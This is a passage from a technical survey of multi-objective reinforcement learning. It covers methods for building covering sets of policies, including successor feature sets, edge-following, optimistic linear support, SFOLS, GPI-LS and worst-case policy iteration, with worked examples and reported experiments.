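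Two other methods reduce computation while keeping the backups exact. Barrett and Narayanan suggest storing a proof with each point, either a direction in which the point is best or the faces that enclose it. If all the proofs still hold after the next backup, the algorithm doesn't need to rebuild the hull. For problems with two features and a fixed number of steps, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a faster method by Lizotte and colleagues that stores the optimal value as a piecewise linear function of the weights.

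### Successor feature sets

Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, extend the same backup to agents that cannot observe the state directly. Such an agent keeps a vector q with the probability of each state. Every policy has a matrix that turns q into expected feature totals, and the successor feature set Φ contains the matrices of all policies. It satisfies

Φ = hull over all actions a of [F_a + γ · Σ_o Φ · T_ao],

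where F_a gives the features of the first step and T_ao updates the probabilities after action a and observation o. Here the hull is the whole convex set, not only its vertices. If the agent can observe the state, each column of a matrix holds the policy's successor features for one state, and the calculation reduces to a separate backup for each state, as in convex hull value iteration.

Brantley and colleagues prove that each backup shrinks the distance between any two candidate sets by at least a factor of γ, where distance is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. With γ = 0.9, 44 backups remove 99% of the initial error. Once Φ is known, the optimal value for weights w is the largest w · Mq over the matrices M in Φ, and the first action of the maximising plan is optimal. The agent can also use Φ to match a target vector of feature totals, such as the average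 from a demonstration. It writes the target as a mixture of totals that its possible first actions can achieve, picks one of them at random using the mixture's probabilities, and sets a new target for the next step.

An exact representation of Φ can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2³¹ deterministic plans of five steps and 2⁶³ of six. Brantley and colleagues therefore fixed a list of directions and kept only the most extreme point in each. They tested this on an 18 × 18 grid and on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The error in new random directions levelled off above zero. Keeping more points reduced it, while adding features or hiding the state increased it. The number of points limited the size of problem they could handle more than anything else did.

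### Following edges between policies

Li and colleagues avoid storing sets for every state by moving along the surface of the feature polytope. With S states and A actions, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose strictly positive weights and solve the ordinary planning problem. This gives a first deterministic policy on the Pareto front.
2. Evaluate the S · (A − 1) policies that differ from the current one in a single state's action, and discard those that another of them dominates.
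3. Build the convex hull of the current policy's totals and the remaining neighbours' totals, and find the faces that meet at the current policy.
4. Keep the faces that lie on the Pareto front and add the new policies at their corners to a queue. Take the next policy from the queue and return to step 2, until the queue is empty.

With three or more features, a flat face can be off the front while one of its edges is on it, so step 4 also checks edges and other lower-dimensional faces. For each, a linear program looks for a non-negative combination of the normals of the adjoining faces in which every entry is positive. (A normal is a vector at right angles to a face, pointing outwards.)

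Looking only at neighbours is enough because a policy is optimal for weights w if no change in a single state improves it under w. The neighbours determine all the weights for which the current policy is optimal, and therefore the faces that meet at its vertex.

The search must also be able to reach every vertex on the front. Li and colleagues prove that none of these vertices is isolated, but they could still form two groups with no edge between them. The following argument rules this out. Any two vertices on the front are each optimal for some strictly positive weights. Weights on the straight line between these two choices are also positive, so every vertex that becomes optimal along the line is on the front. Wherever the optimal vertex changes, the old and new ones share a face of optimal points, and the edges of that face connect them.

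The method requires every state to have a positive probability of being the start. Suppose instead that a robot always starts in one room, where it can either stop and receive totals of (0, 2) or continue to a second room. There, turning left gives (0, 1) and turning right gives (2, 0). If the current policy is "stop, and turn left if in the second room", changing the first action gives a dominated policy, and changing the second has no effect on the totals. Reaching (2, 0) requires both changes, so the search never finds it. Giving every state a small chance of being the start fixes this. A policy that is optimal under such a distribution is optimal from every state, so the resulting set still covers the original start, though it may contain unnecessary policies.

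The second condition is that the transitions and features contain no coincidences. Li and colleagues prove that, for almost all problems, the policies at neighbouring vertices differ in one state, but exceptions are easy to construct. If an agent visits two states equally often and picks up a red or a blue item in each, its possible totals are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The policies at the two vertices, (2, 0) and (0, 2), differ in both states. A search from (2, 0) first reaches (1, 1), which is not a vertex, so step 3 does not apply as stated. Such coincidences have probability zero when the transitions and features are random numbers, but grid worlds with whole-number features often contain them.

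Luo and Pappas derive a similar result for long-run average costs by counting constraints. Along an edge of the occupancy polytope, only one action can have a positive frequency besides those used by the policy at one end, so the policies at the two ends differ in one state. The segment between their cost vectors may not lie entirely on the Pareto front even if neither policy is dominated, although Luo and Pappas state that it does. For example, if the robot chooses among its five routes in a single state, routes A and C differ only in that state and neither is dominated, but route B dominates their midpoint, (4, 4). The local hull in step 3 is therefore necessary. In Luo and Pappas's sensor problem, every vertex on the front belongs to a policy that transmits once the time since the last successful update reaches a threshold. They only need to check the next higher and next lower thresholds,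 so they can trace the front without solving any planning problem.

For N vertices, S states and A actions, edge-following needs one planning run and N · S · (A − 1) policy evaluations, plus the computation of the local hulls. Li and colleagues compare it with optimistic linear support, which only needs a solver that handles one reward at a time but must run that solver for every vertex. In tests with five and eight states and four features, optimistic linear support's running time rose steeply as the problems grew, while edge-following's stayed manageable. With three features, edge-following also found every face of the front and was much faster than a benchmark that evaluated all deterministic policies. With eight states and seven actions, there are about 5.8 million such policies, but each has only 48 neighbours.

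These problems are very small, and the advantage may not carry over to large ones. A planner often needs only a few rounds of policy evaluation to find an optimal policy, whereas an environment with 10,000 states and ten actions gives each policy 90,000 neighbours. Successor features can reduce this work. If π′ differs from π only by taking action a in state s, then

ψ(π′) − ψ(π) = N′(s) · [ψ(s, a; π) − ψ(s, π(s); π)],

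where N′(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under π′. Evaluating the successor features of π once therefore gives the direction from π to every neighbour.

### Querying the faces of the current hull

Another approach needs only an ordinary planner that finds the best policy for a given weight vector. It builds the convex hull of the feature totals found so far, then runs the planner using each face's outward normal as the weight vector. If the resulting policy's totals lie beyond that face, the algorithm adds them as a new point and updates the hull. When no face yields a new point, the hull is the whole feature polytope, because any missing vertex would lie beyond at least one face.

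Yang uses this method to find the smallest lossless menu of first actions. The planner breaks ties by maximising the first feature, then the second, and so on, so it always returns a vertex. Before testing faces, the algorithm finds the polytope's dimension r by querying directions orthogonal to everything it has found, along with their opposites. This takes at most 1 + 2d(r + 1) queries for d features.

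For the robot with five routes, a query with zero weights returns A = (8, 0), because the tie-break favours red items. Querying (1, 0) returns A again, and (−1, 0) returns C = (0, 8). Querying (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the line from A to C, returns B = (6, 5), so the polytope is two-dimensional. The edges from A to B and from B to C pass their tests with normals (5, 2) and (1, 2). Testing the edge from C to A with its normal (−1, −1) returns a new route, D = (2, 2). The new edges from C to D and from D to A then pass with normals (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). These nine queries find all four necessary routes and prove that there are no others.

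The amount of computation depends on the number of vertices, v. Yang bounds the face queries by v · 2ᵛ and the total time by 2^O(v) times a polynomial in the size of the input. For a fixed number of features, the query bound is much higher than necessary. A face of an r-dimensional hull is determined by r of its points, so each pass tests at most C(v, r) faces. For 20 vertices and two features, this gives at most 3,800 queries instead of 21 million. Part of the exponential time comes from the set cover problem for menus. A designer who wants a policy set can skip that problem, because each query already returns a policy. Even so, v can be superpolynomial in the size of the environment.

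Yang proves the time bound for layered graphs in which every action has a deterministic outcome. The same queries work with random transitions as long as the planner returns a vertex.

More features make it harder to confirm that the set is complete. *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* (2013), which presents methods for building caches of policies for parts of a large environment, notes that the convex hull of m points in d dimensions can have on the order of m^⌊d/2⌋ faces. A hull with 100 vertices has 100 edges in two dimensions, but can have 4,850 faces in four dimensions and about 3.5 million in eight. A planner may therefore find every necessary policy early and spend most of its time confirming that there are no more.

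*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines face-by-face search with set-valued backups. It approximates each state's set by the convex hull of nearby grid points. Instead of checking the whole grid, it uses an integer program to search for a grid point beyond each face of the current hull. Every successful search adds a point, and the bounded region contains finitely many grid points, so the process must end.

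Stopping a face search early is risky because small gaps at the faces don't guarantee small regret. Suppose the planner has found (0, 1), (0, −1) and (10, 0), and the only missing vertex is (12, 0.3). At the length-1 weights normal to the face it lies beyond, the missing vertex is worth only 0.5 more than that face. At weights (1, 0), which lie between the normals of two faces, the regret is 2.

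## How does optimistic linear support choose which rewards to train on?

Optimistic linear support can stop early with a guarantee when the weight set is a polytope, such as the simplex, unlike a search of the hull's faces. It trains only at corner weights, and the largest regret always occurs at one of these. It also bounds how much the agent could gain at each corner weight, so the agent can start with the one that has the largest potential gain. The order matters when each new policy takes a full training run instead of a quick calculation.

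### From hidden states to unknown rewards

The method comes from work on partially observable decision processes, in which the agent cannot see the state and instead keeps a belief, a list of the probability of each state. The expected value of a fixed plan is the average of its values from each state, weighted by these probabilities, so it is linear in the belief. The best achievable value is therefore a maximum of linear functions, as it is for a linear reward family. The belief corresponds to the weight vector, and the plan's values from each state correspond to the feature totals. Beliefs also form a simplex, because probabilities are non-negative and sum to one.

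Cheng's 1988 *Algorithms for partially observable Markov decision processes* introduced the linear support algorithm, which collects these linear functions until it has every one that is best somewhere. According to the tutorial *Cheng's Linear Support Algorithm*, the algorithm picks any belief, finds the best linear function there and provisionally treats it as the best everywhere. It then checks the corners of the region where this function is the best found so far. If it finds a new function at a corner, it adds that function and checks the corners of the new regions. The collection is complete when no corner yields a new function. Cheng also gave a version that stops earlier with an approximate answer.

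Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2014), in *Linear Support for Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs*, applied the idea to problems with several objectives. In a coordination graph, each agent chooses an action, and the payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few agents. Their longer article, *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (2015), describes an algorithm that repeatedly picks the weight vector with the largest possible improvement and solves the single-objective problem it defines. With small and medium numbers of objectives, this was faster than carrying sets of vectors through the calculation. Roijers's 2016 thesis, *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning*, turned the method into a general framework called optimistic linear support, which can use any single-reward solver. In 2022, Alegre and colleagues combined it with successor features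 and called the result SFOLS.

### The loop

With two features, we can plot the value of each policy against the first weight as a straight line. The value of the set-max policy, V_Π(w), follows whichever line is highest, so its graph is a chain of straight pieces. The corner weights are the points where the chain bends, together with its two ends. In general, they come from the vertices of the polyhedron of all pairs (w, x) for which

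w is in W and x ≥ ψ(π) · w for every policy π in Π.

With three features, a typical corner weight is a point where three policies tie for best, a point on an edge of the simplex where two tie, or a corner of the simplex.

SFOLS works as follows:

1. Put the extreme points of the simplex, which each give all the weight to one feature, into a queue with the highest priority.
2. Take the weight vector with the highest priority from the queue, train a policy for that reward and calculate its feature totals.
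3. If the totals are new, delete every weight vector in the queue at which the new policy is better than the old set, since these are no longer corner weights.
4. Find the corner weights that the new policy creates and add them to the queue, each with a priority.
5. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty, or until no priority exceeds an acceptable loss ε.

In step 4, SFOLS considers only the old policies that were best at a weight vector it has just solved or deleted. It takes every group of d − 1 elements from these policies and the nearby boundaries of the simplex, and calculates the point on the group's boundaries where the new policy and the group's policies have equal value. This point is not a corner weight if another policy has a higher value there, so an implementation has to discard such points.

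### The optimistic bound

The priority of a corner weight w is U(w) − V_Π(w), where U(w) is an upper bound on the optimal value. SFOLS calculates U(w) with a linear program:

maximise y · w over all vectors y for which y · w′ ≤ V(w′) at every solved weight vector w′.

Here y stands for the feature totals of a policy that may not exist. The totals of the optimal policy for w satisfy all the constraints, because no policy can exceed the optimum at a solved weight vector. U(w) is therefore at least V(w).

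Alegre and colleagues show that this program is the dual of one that Nemecek and Parr proposed in 2021. Nemecek and Parr's program minimises α₁V(w₁) + … + αₙV(wₙ) over non-negative αs for which α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ = w. On the simplex, the αs must add up to one, so U(w) is the lowest average of the solved optima, weighted by αs that also average their weight vectors to w. Kim and colleagues apply the same convexity bound in PALM, but to a fixed grid instead of corner weights.

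For the robot with five routes and simplex weights, the method needs five solves:

| Solve | Red weight | Value of the current set | Upper bound | Priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | highest | Route A |
| 2 | 0 | none | none | highest | Route C |
| 3 | 1/2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | Route B, worth 5.5 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 5.33 | 6.33 | 1 | No improvement |
| 5 | 5/7 | 5.71 | 6.57 | 6/7 | No improvement |

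The first two solves show only that no route collects more than eight items of either colour. The linear program therefore allows for a hypothetical route with totals (8, 8), which would be worth 8 at even weights. Solving at even weights shows that no route collects more than 11 items altogether. At red weight 1/3, the best hypothetical route is now (3, 8), worth 6.33, which is 1 more than B and C are each worth at that weight. The last two solves find no new route, but they prove that {A, B, C} covers the simplex.

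### Why the largest regret is at a corner weight

SFOLS depends on a theorem from Cheng's thesis: for any finite set of policies, the largest regret over the weight set occurs at a corner weight. To prove it, we divide the weight set into cells, one per policy. The cell of π contains the weights under which π is the best policy in the set. Each cell is the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities, so it is a polytope, and its vertices are corner weights.

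Inside the cell of π, the regret is V(w) − ψ(π) · w. The optimal value V is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, and it stays convex when we subtract a linear function. Any w in the cell is a weighted average λ₁c₁ + … + λₖcₖ of the cell's vertices, so convexity gives

V(w) − V_Π(w) ≤ λ₁[V(c₁) − V_Π(c₁)] + … + λₖ[V(cₖ) − V_Π(cₖ)].

The right side is an average of the regrets at the vertices, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Every w lies in some cell, which proves the theorem.

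With only routes A and C, for example, the regret is zero up to a red weight of 1/3. It then rises to 1.5 at the corner weight of 1/2 and falls back to zero at 5/7.

If the regret is zero at every corner weight, it is zero everywhere, and the agent can stop with exact coverage. The theorem also justifies stopping early. The regret at a corner weight is never more than its priority, so if no priority exceeds ε, the regret is at most ε for every reward. If the robot's designer accepts a regret of up to 1, three solves are enough, because the remaining priorities are 1 and 6/7. The true regret is already zero at that point, but the priorities only guarantee that it is at most 1.

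The proof works for any weight set that is a polytope. If each weight ranges from −1 to 1, the weight set is a square. The first four solves, at its corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), return B, A, C and D respectively. The new corner weights are the four points on the square's edges where policies tie and the point (0, 0). Every policy is worth zero at (0, 0), so only the four edge points need solves to confirm that the set is complete.

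The unit ball is not a polytope because every point on its boundary is an extreme point, so no finite list of corner weights is enough. A square of weights avoids this problem. In the earlier example, where a face search missed the vertex (12, 0.3), linear support with each weight between −1 and 1 would test the extreme point (1, 1). The regret there is 2.3, the largest in the square.

### How many training runs this takes

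With an exact solver, each solve either finds a new policy or confirms a corner weight of the final set, so the number of solves is at most the number of policies in that set plus the number of its corner weights. With two features and n ≥ 2 necessary policies, the final chain has n − 1 bends. The solves at the two ends each find a new policy, so only the bends need confirming. The total is therefore at most n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1 solves, or five for the robot.

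This count assumes that the solver returns a vertex whenever several policies tie. If the robot had a sixth route with totals (3, 6.5), halfway between B and C, a solver could return it at red weight 1/3. SFOLS would then add it because its totals are new, even though the set doesn't need it for any reward. An implementation can avoid this by adding a policy only if it strictly raises the value at the weights it was trained for.

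Adding features greatly increases the number of corner weights. A corner weight where d policies tie is normal to a face of the hull, so the number of corner weights can grow as quickly as the number of faces. Finding them also takes longer, because SFOLS has to check more combinations of old policies and boundaries. If 20 of these are relevant to a new policy, it has to check 20 combinations with two features, 1,140 with four and 77,520 with eight.

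Alegre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for the vertex discovery problem, where every state is its own feature. SFOLS can solve that problem in principle, but the number of corner weights grows exponentially with the number of features. On a grid with 400 cells, SFOLS would need 400 training runs, one for each extreme point of the simplex, before it could choose its first corner weight inside the simplex.

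Using a fixed list of candidate weights avoids calculating corner weights, but coverage then depends on how the list is spaced. Kim and colleagues placed 48 weight vectors on a three-feature simplex in three ways. They counted a point as covered if some vector differed from it in each weight by at most 40% of that weight plus 1/80. Random and evenly spaced vectors both left gaps, while PALM's spacing covered the whole simplex. A designer can calculate the size of such a list before training, whereas the number of corner weights depends on a polytope that the agent has not yet explored.

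### What an approximate solver guarantees

Reinforcement learning rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. Suppose the solver always returns a policy within ε of the optimum for the weights it receives. When the queue is empty, the agent has trained at every corner weight of its current set, so the regret at each is at most ε. By Cheng's theorem, the regret is then at most ε for all weights, however many policies the set contains.

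If the solver is approximate, stopping before the queue is empty can leave more regret than the priorities indicate, because the optimistic bound treats the values found so far as exact. Suppose the solver returns route E instead of B at even weights, an error of 1. The set {A, C, E} has new corner weights at red weights 0.4 and 6/11. If the planner records 4.5 as the optimum at even weights, its upper bound at 6/11 is 4.82, although B is worth 5.55 there. The two corners have priorities of 0.4 and 0.45, respectively, so a designer who accepts a loss of 0.5 would stop, even though the regret at 6/11 is 1.18.

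We can correct the bound by adding ε to every recorded value. On the simplex this raises every upper bound by ε, so stopping when no priority exceeds τ guarantees a regret of at most τ + ε. In the example, this is 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, which is above the true regret. Roijers's thesis gives bounds for every intermediate set even when the solver is approximate, and *Bounded approximations for linear multi-objective planning under uncertainty* presents a version of the algorithm for approximate planners. However, all these guarantees require a known limit on the solver's error, and training a neural network for a fixed number of steps does not provide one.

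### SFOLS in practice

Alegre and colleagues tested SFOLS in three environments. They compared it with training on randomly chosen rewards and with the worst-case method of Zahavy and colleagues, which trains on the reward under which the current policy set does worst.

| Environment | Features | Discount factor | Steps per policy | Main result for SFOLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 0.99 | 100,000 | All ten necessary policies by iteration 13 |
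| Four Room | 3 | 0.95 | 1,000,000 | Continued to improve after worst-case training levelled off |
| Reacher | 4 | 0.9 | 200,000 | Solved after five iterations |

In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine environment mentioned earlier, the agent must weigh treasure against time. The 10 × 11 grid contains ten treasures, and each is the best destination for some weights, so the covering set has ten policies. Alegre and colleagues measured the average value over 64 test rewards and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds.

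Worst-case training stopped with an incomplete set because it adds no policies once the worst-case value is as high as possible. SFOLS continued and had all ten policies after 13 iterations, so only three training runs failed to add a necessary policy. When the agent combined its policies with generalised policy improvement, the first three policies were enough to reproduce all ten, because the agent could switch between them while acting.

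Four Room is a 13 × 13 grid with four objects of each of three types. The state records the agent's position and which objects it has collected, so there are up to 692,224 states. Worst-case training had the better set of policies for the first five iterations, but then it levelled off and SFOLS overtook it. A designer who could train only a few policies would have done better with worst-case training here.

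Alegre and colleagues also tested a method by Alver and Precup that trains one policy per feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on the others. It did poorly, which they attribute to the method being designed for undiscounted rewards. The test rewards may also have contributed, because none had negative weights and the method trains each policy to avoid two of the three object types.

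In Reacher, a two-jointed robotic arm gets more reward the closer its tip is to each of four targets, and neural networks learn the successor features. SFOLS reached its final performance after five iterations, while the other methods were still slightly below that level after 15. Alegre and colleagues then changed the reward at random every 10,000 steps. The policies from SFOLS, combined by generalised policy improvement, always performed about as well as or better than those from the other methods. An ordinary deep Q-network, which had to relearn after each change, struggled.

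These results show that the final sets are good, but they provide less evidence about the effect of the optimistic bound. SFOLS always begins with the extreme points, so in Reacher the first four of five iterations trained one policy per target, and the priorities could influence only the fifth. In Deep Sea Treasure, the first two of the three policies that reproduced the full set were also trained at extreme points, and the third was trained at the only corner weight available. Comparing SFOLS with a version that trains at corner weights in random order would measure the effect of the bound more directly.

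The experiments also measure average performance, whereas Cheng's theorem concerns the largest regret. Alegre and colleagues also report hypervolume, the volume of the region between the policies' feature totals and a fixed reference point, but warn that a varied set of poor policies can have a large hypervolume. In Reacher, worst-case training had a larger hypervolume than SFOLS for the first six iterations, even though SFOLS had solved the task after five.

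### Ranking by a guaranteed gain

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the optimistic bound is often so loose that the agent trains on rewards where it has little to gain. In the robot example, the bound gives a priority of 4 to a reward where the true gain is 1.5, and priorities of 1 and 6/7 to rewards where there is nothing to gain.

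The GPI-LS algorithm still chooses among the corner weights, but ranks them by a lower bound on the possible improvement. For each corner weight w, it calculates the value the agent would obtain by using generalised policy improvement to combine its existing policies, then subtracts the value of the best single policy at w. An optimal policy for w must improve on the set by at least this difference.

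This lower bound is more informative in some environments than in others. If the robot chooses its route with a single action, the successor features of that action give the totals of route B, even if no policy in the set takes it. The priority at even weights is then exactly 1.5, and the priorities at the other two corner weights are zero. But suppose route B begins in a corridor where the robot would turn back without collecting anything under either the policy for A or the policy for C. Combining these policies gains nothing, so the priority at even weights is zero although the regret is 1.5. A low priority in GPI-LS therefore does not prove that a corner weight is covered, and the algorithm has to train at every corner weight before it can stop with a guarantee. The optimistic bound locates the gain less precisely but can justify stopping early.

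GPI-LS also handles unfinished training differently. If training on a corner weight reaches its step limit before meeting the stopping criterion, GPI-LS keeps the partly trained policy and can return to that corner weight later. It starts each training run from the best policy it already has for the chosen weights, and it removes policies that are no longer best for any weights. Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI-LS finds a convex coverage set in finitely many iterations if each completed training run gives an optimal policy, and an ε-approximate set if each gives an ε-optimal one. The proof is the same as for SFOLS, because the ranking changes only the order in which the agent visits corner weights.

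A second algorithm, GPI-PD, adds a learned model of the environment and trains partly on simulated steps. It starts more simulations from states where switching to another policy in the set would change the estimated value most. For a step with features φ that leads from state s to s′ by action a, the priority is proportional to

|φ · w + γ · max over a′ and π′ of ψ(s′, a′; π′) · w − ψ(s, a; π) · w|,

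where π is the policy in training and π′ ranges over the whole set. With only one policy, this becomes the usual rule of replaying the steps whose outcomes differ most from the agent's predictions.

In Deep Sea Treasure, Alegre and colleagues allowed only 4,000 training steps per iteration, compared with 100,000 in the 2022 experiments. SFOLS ended with an incomplete set because it added undertrained policies and treated their values as optimal, the same error as with route E above. GPI-LS quickly brought the largest regret close to zero, and GPI-PD did so in even fewer steps. The results were similar in Minecart, where a cart collects two types of ore and is rewarded for saving fuel. A third method, Envelope, which trains one network on randomly chosen weights, learned most slowly at first in Minecart but ended with a slightly higher average value than SFOLS.

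In a third test, a simulated one-legged robot had to balance speed against jumping height. SFOLS cannot handle the robot's continuous actions, so Alegre and colleagues compared their algorithms with PGMORL, an evolutionary method that trains six agents in parallel. GPI-LS and GPI-PD achieved higher average values even though PGMORL could use ten times as many interactions with the environment. The largest regret is unknown here because nobody has computed the optimal set.

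The comparison with SFOLS strongly supports GPI-LS for short training runs, but it does not isolate the effect of the new ranking. GPI-LS can also return to unfinished corner weights, and with only 4,000 steps per iteration, that ability may explain much of the difference. SFOLS also found the full set when training runs were long, as they were in 2022.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Because Cheng's theorem doesn't depend on how the agent finds each policy, later work has replaced the learning algorithm and kept the corner weights. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses optimistic linear support to choose weights for agents that reconfigure a power grid. It trains them with a multi-objective version of proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that adjusts a policy directly in small steps. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement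 Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) does the same with GPI-LS for trucks. In each round, it trains on several of the highest-ranked corner weights and on weights from earlier rounds. GPI-LS also remains a standard comparison method, for example in the species conservation experiments of *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

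In 2025, Alegre and colleagues used corner weights to build a smaller set of policies for an agent that can combine them more flexibly. Their method, the Option Keyboard Basis (OKB), trains a new policy only at a corner weight where the agent cannot already behave optimally by combining existing policies. They compared OKB with a version that draws its training weights uniformly from the simplex. This comparison gives more direct evidence about the choice of weights than the 2022 experiments.

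Both versions performed well in Minecart, but the version with random weights did clearly worse in a motorway driving task with three features. In a third task, a robotic arm had to move a block towards two, four, six or eight target locations, with one feature per target. The advantage of choosing weights carefully shrank as the number of features grew. Alegre and colleagues explain that more features give the agent more ways to combine its policies, so it depends less on which ones it has trained.

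## What set comes from training against the worst-case reward?

A designer who wants to guarantee a minimum value can train each new policy on the reward under which the current set earns the least, instead of the one where a new policy might add the most. Zahavy and colleagues build policy sets this way. With exact training, their method reaches the highest worst-case value any set can have. However, a single policy can reach the same value, and the method may stop before it finds policies that would add a lot of value under other rewards.

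### The algorithm

The weight set is the unit ball. The method, worst-case policy iteration, works as follows:

1. Draw a random weight vector and train the first policy for it.
2. Find the weight vector of length at most 1 for which the set-max policy has the lowest value.
3. Train a policy for that reward.
4. If the new policy earns more under that reward than every policy in the set, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

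Step 2 minimises the largest of several dot products over a ball. This is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly, with no training. Almost all the computation is in step 3.

Suppose the robot with five routes starts with A = (8, 0). The next table shows each round.

| Current set | Worst-case weights | Value of the set | Best route there | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | (−1, 0) | −8 | C | 0 |
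| {A, C} | (−0.71, −0.71) | −5.66 | D | −2.83 |
| {A, C, D} | (−0.71, −0.71) | −2.83 | D | −2.83 |

In the last round, training returns a route already in the set, so the method stops with {A, C, D} and never finds route B. At weights (0.71, 0.71), B is worth 7.78 while A and C are worth 5.66 each, a regret of 2.12. Route D alone has the same worst-case value as the full set, −2.83, so adding A and C does not improve the guarantee.

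### The worst-case value is a distance

As before, let K be the convex hull of the set's feature totals. For a fixed point y, the unit-ball weights that make w · y smallest point directly away from y, and the resulting value is −‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of y. The set-max value under w is the largest w · y over K, so the minimax theorem gives

min over w of max over y in K of w · y = max over y in K of min over w of w · y = −(min over y in K of ‖y‖).

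The worst-case value of a set is therefore minus the distance from the origin to K. If y\* is the point of K nearest to the origin, the worst-case weights are −y\*/‖y\*‖. For {A, C}, the nearest point is (4, 4), at a distance of 5.66.

Training for these weights amounts to looking for a policy whose totals ψ satisfy ψ · y\* < ‖y\*‖². If one exists, a small step from y\* towards ψ leads to a point closer to the origin, because for small α

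‖y\* + α(ψ − y\*)‖² ≈ ‖y\*‖² + 2α(ψ · y\* − ‖y\*‖²).

Every policy that the method adds therefore strictly raises the worst-case value. Zahavy and colleagues prove this for features that are non-negative and not all zero, but the geometric argument requires only that K not contain the origin. If K does contain the origin, the worst-case value is zero and cannot rise further, because every policy is worth zero when all the weights are zero.

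The theorem also states that when the method stops, adding any single policy would not raise the worst-case value. The geometry determines this final value, although Zahavy and colleagues write that in general they can say nothing about it. At the last step, y · y\* ≥ ‖y\*‖² for every achievable y. Since y · y\* is at most ‖y‖ · ‖y\*‖, no achievable point is closer to the origin than y\*. The final value is therefore minus the distance from the origin to the whole feature polytope, and no set of any size can do better. If training always returns a deterministic policy, the method must stop, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and it never adds the same one twice.

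A policy is active if it attains the set's worst-case value at the worst-case weights. Zahavy and colleagues prove that deleting all inactive policies leaves the worst-case value unchanged, and that the method can continue from the reduced set and still strictly improve. Deleting them saves memory but can greatly reduce coverage. In the final set {A, C, D}, only D is active. Deleting A and C leaves the worst-case value at −2.83 but raises the largest regret over the unit ball from 2.12 to 6.32.

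The starting policy also affects what the set covers. A random first weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction, which gives these outcomes for the robot:

| First route | Approximate chance | Final set | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 74% | {A, C, D} | −2.83 | 2.12 |
| B | 12% | {B, D} | −2.83 | 6 |
| D | 15% | {D} | −2.83 | 6.32 |

All three sets are optimal by the method's criterion. Alegre and colleagues likewise observe that the method gives no guarantee for rewards other than the worst-case one.

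The shape of the weight set also matters. If each weight ranges from −1 to 1 and the features are non-negative, the worst reward gives every feature a weight of −1, whatever policies have been found, so the method adds at most one policy after the first. On the simplex, a robot that starts with A adds C and then B, which happens to give exact coverage. If it starts with B, it adds only C and stops with a regret of 2 for the reward that counts only red items.

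### One policy can match the whole set

The nearest point y\* is a weighted average of the feature totals of policies in the set. Suppose an agent picks one of these policies at random at the start, using the same weights as probabilities, and follows it throughout. Its expected feature totals are y\*, so its value is at least −‖y\*‖ under every reward in the unit ball. The whole set has the same guarantee, but this agent doesn't need to know the reward.

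By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them, so the agent needs to mix at most d + 1 policies. If K does not contain the origin, d policies are enough, because y\* then lies on the boundary of K. The agent can also avoid the initial draw by following the single randomised policy that has the mixture's occupancy measure. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) uses this conversion, which Syed, Bowling and Schapire proved correct in 2008.

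Learning the reward before acting therefore does not improve the worst-case return, at least when the weight set is convex. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) prove the corresponding equality for any convex and compact set of reward functions. An example from the notes shows why convexity matters. An agent has one state and two actions, and either the first action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the second gives 0, or the reverse. With γ = 0.9, an agent that never sees a reward can guarantee an expected discounted return of only 5, by choosing each action with equal probability. If it sees its first reward, it can work out which reward function it faces and guarantee 9.5. An agent that knows the reward function from the start gets 10.

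Suppose every average of the two rewards is also possible. One of these averages gives 0.5 for both actions, so every policy earns 5 under it, and no amount of information can raise the guarantee above 5. The unit ball and the simplex both contain such averages. By the worst-case standard, keeping several policies for these weight sets is useful only if the agent is not allowed to randomise.

When the dynamics are known, a planner can find the best single policy without building a policy set. Grand-Clément writes the problem as a search over occupancy measures for the highest worst-case value, which is a linear program when the rewards form a finite list or a polytope. The best policy may depend on the start distribution, even though an ordinary decision process always has a policy that is optimal from every state.

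### Indicator features and the grid-world experiment

When exactly one feature equals 1 at each step and the others are 0, we can calculate an upper limit on the worst-case value without knowing the dynamics. The discounted feature totals, multiplied by 1 − γ, are then non-negative and sum to one. The shortest such vector has every entry equal to 1/d, and its length is 1/√d. The worst-case value of any set is therefore at most −1/√d, or −1/((1 − γ)√d) without the factor 1 − γ. With five features, the normalised limit is −0.447.

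Zahavy and colleagues give an example in which d policies reach this limit. An agent that can divide its discounted time equally among the d features can reach the limit with one policy. Under any reward in the unit ball, that policy earns the average of the weights, which is at least −1/√d.

The first experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with four kinds of item and a fifth feature for empty cells. Each policy had 500,000 steps of training and another 500,000 to estimate its feature totals. The worst-case value rose with each added policy and reached the limit after three iterations. A comparison with ten features included two simpler methods, one training on a single feature at a time and the other on random reward vectors of length 1. All three methods improved as policies were added, but worst-case training achieved a clearly higher worst-case value.

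The results for average performance are more surprising, since the method doesn't try to maximise it. Zahavy and colleagues drew 500 test rewards from the unit ball and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows how many policies each method needed to reach a given average value.

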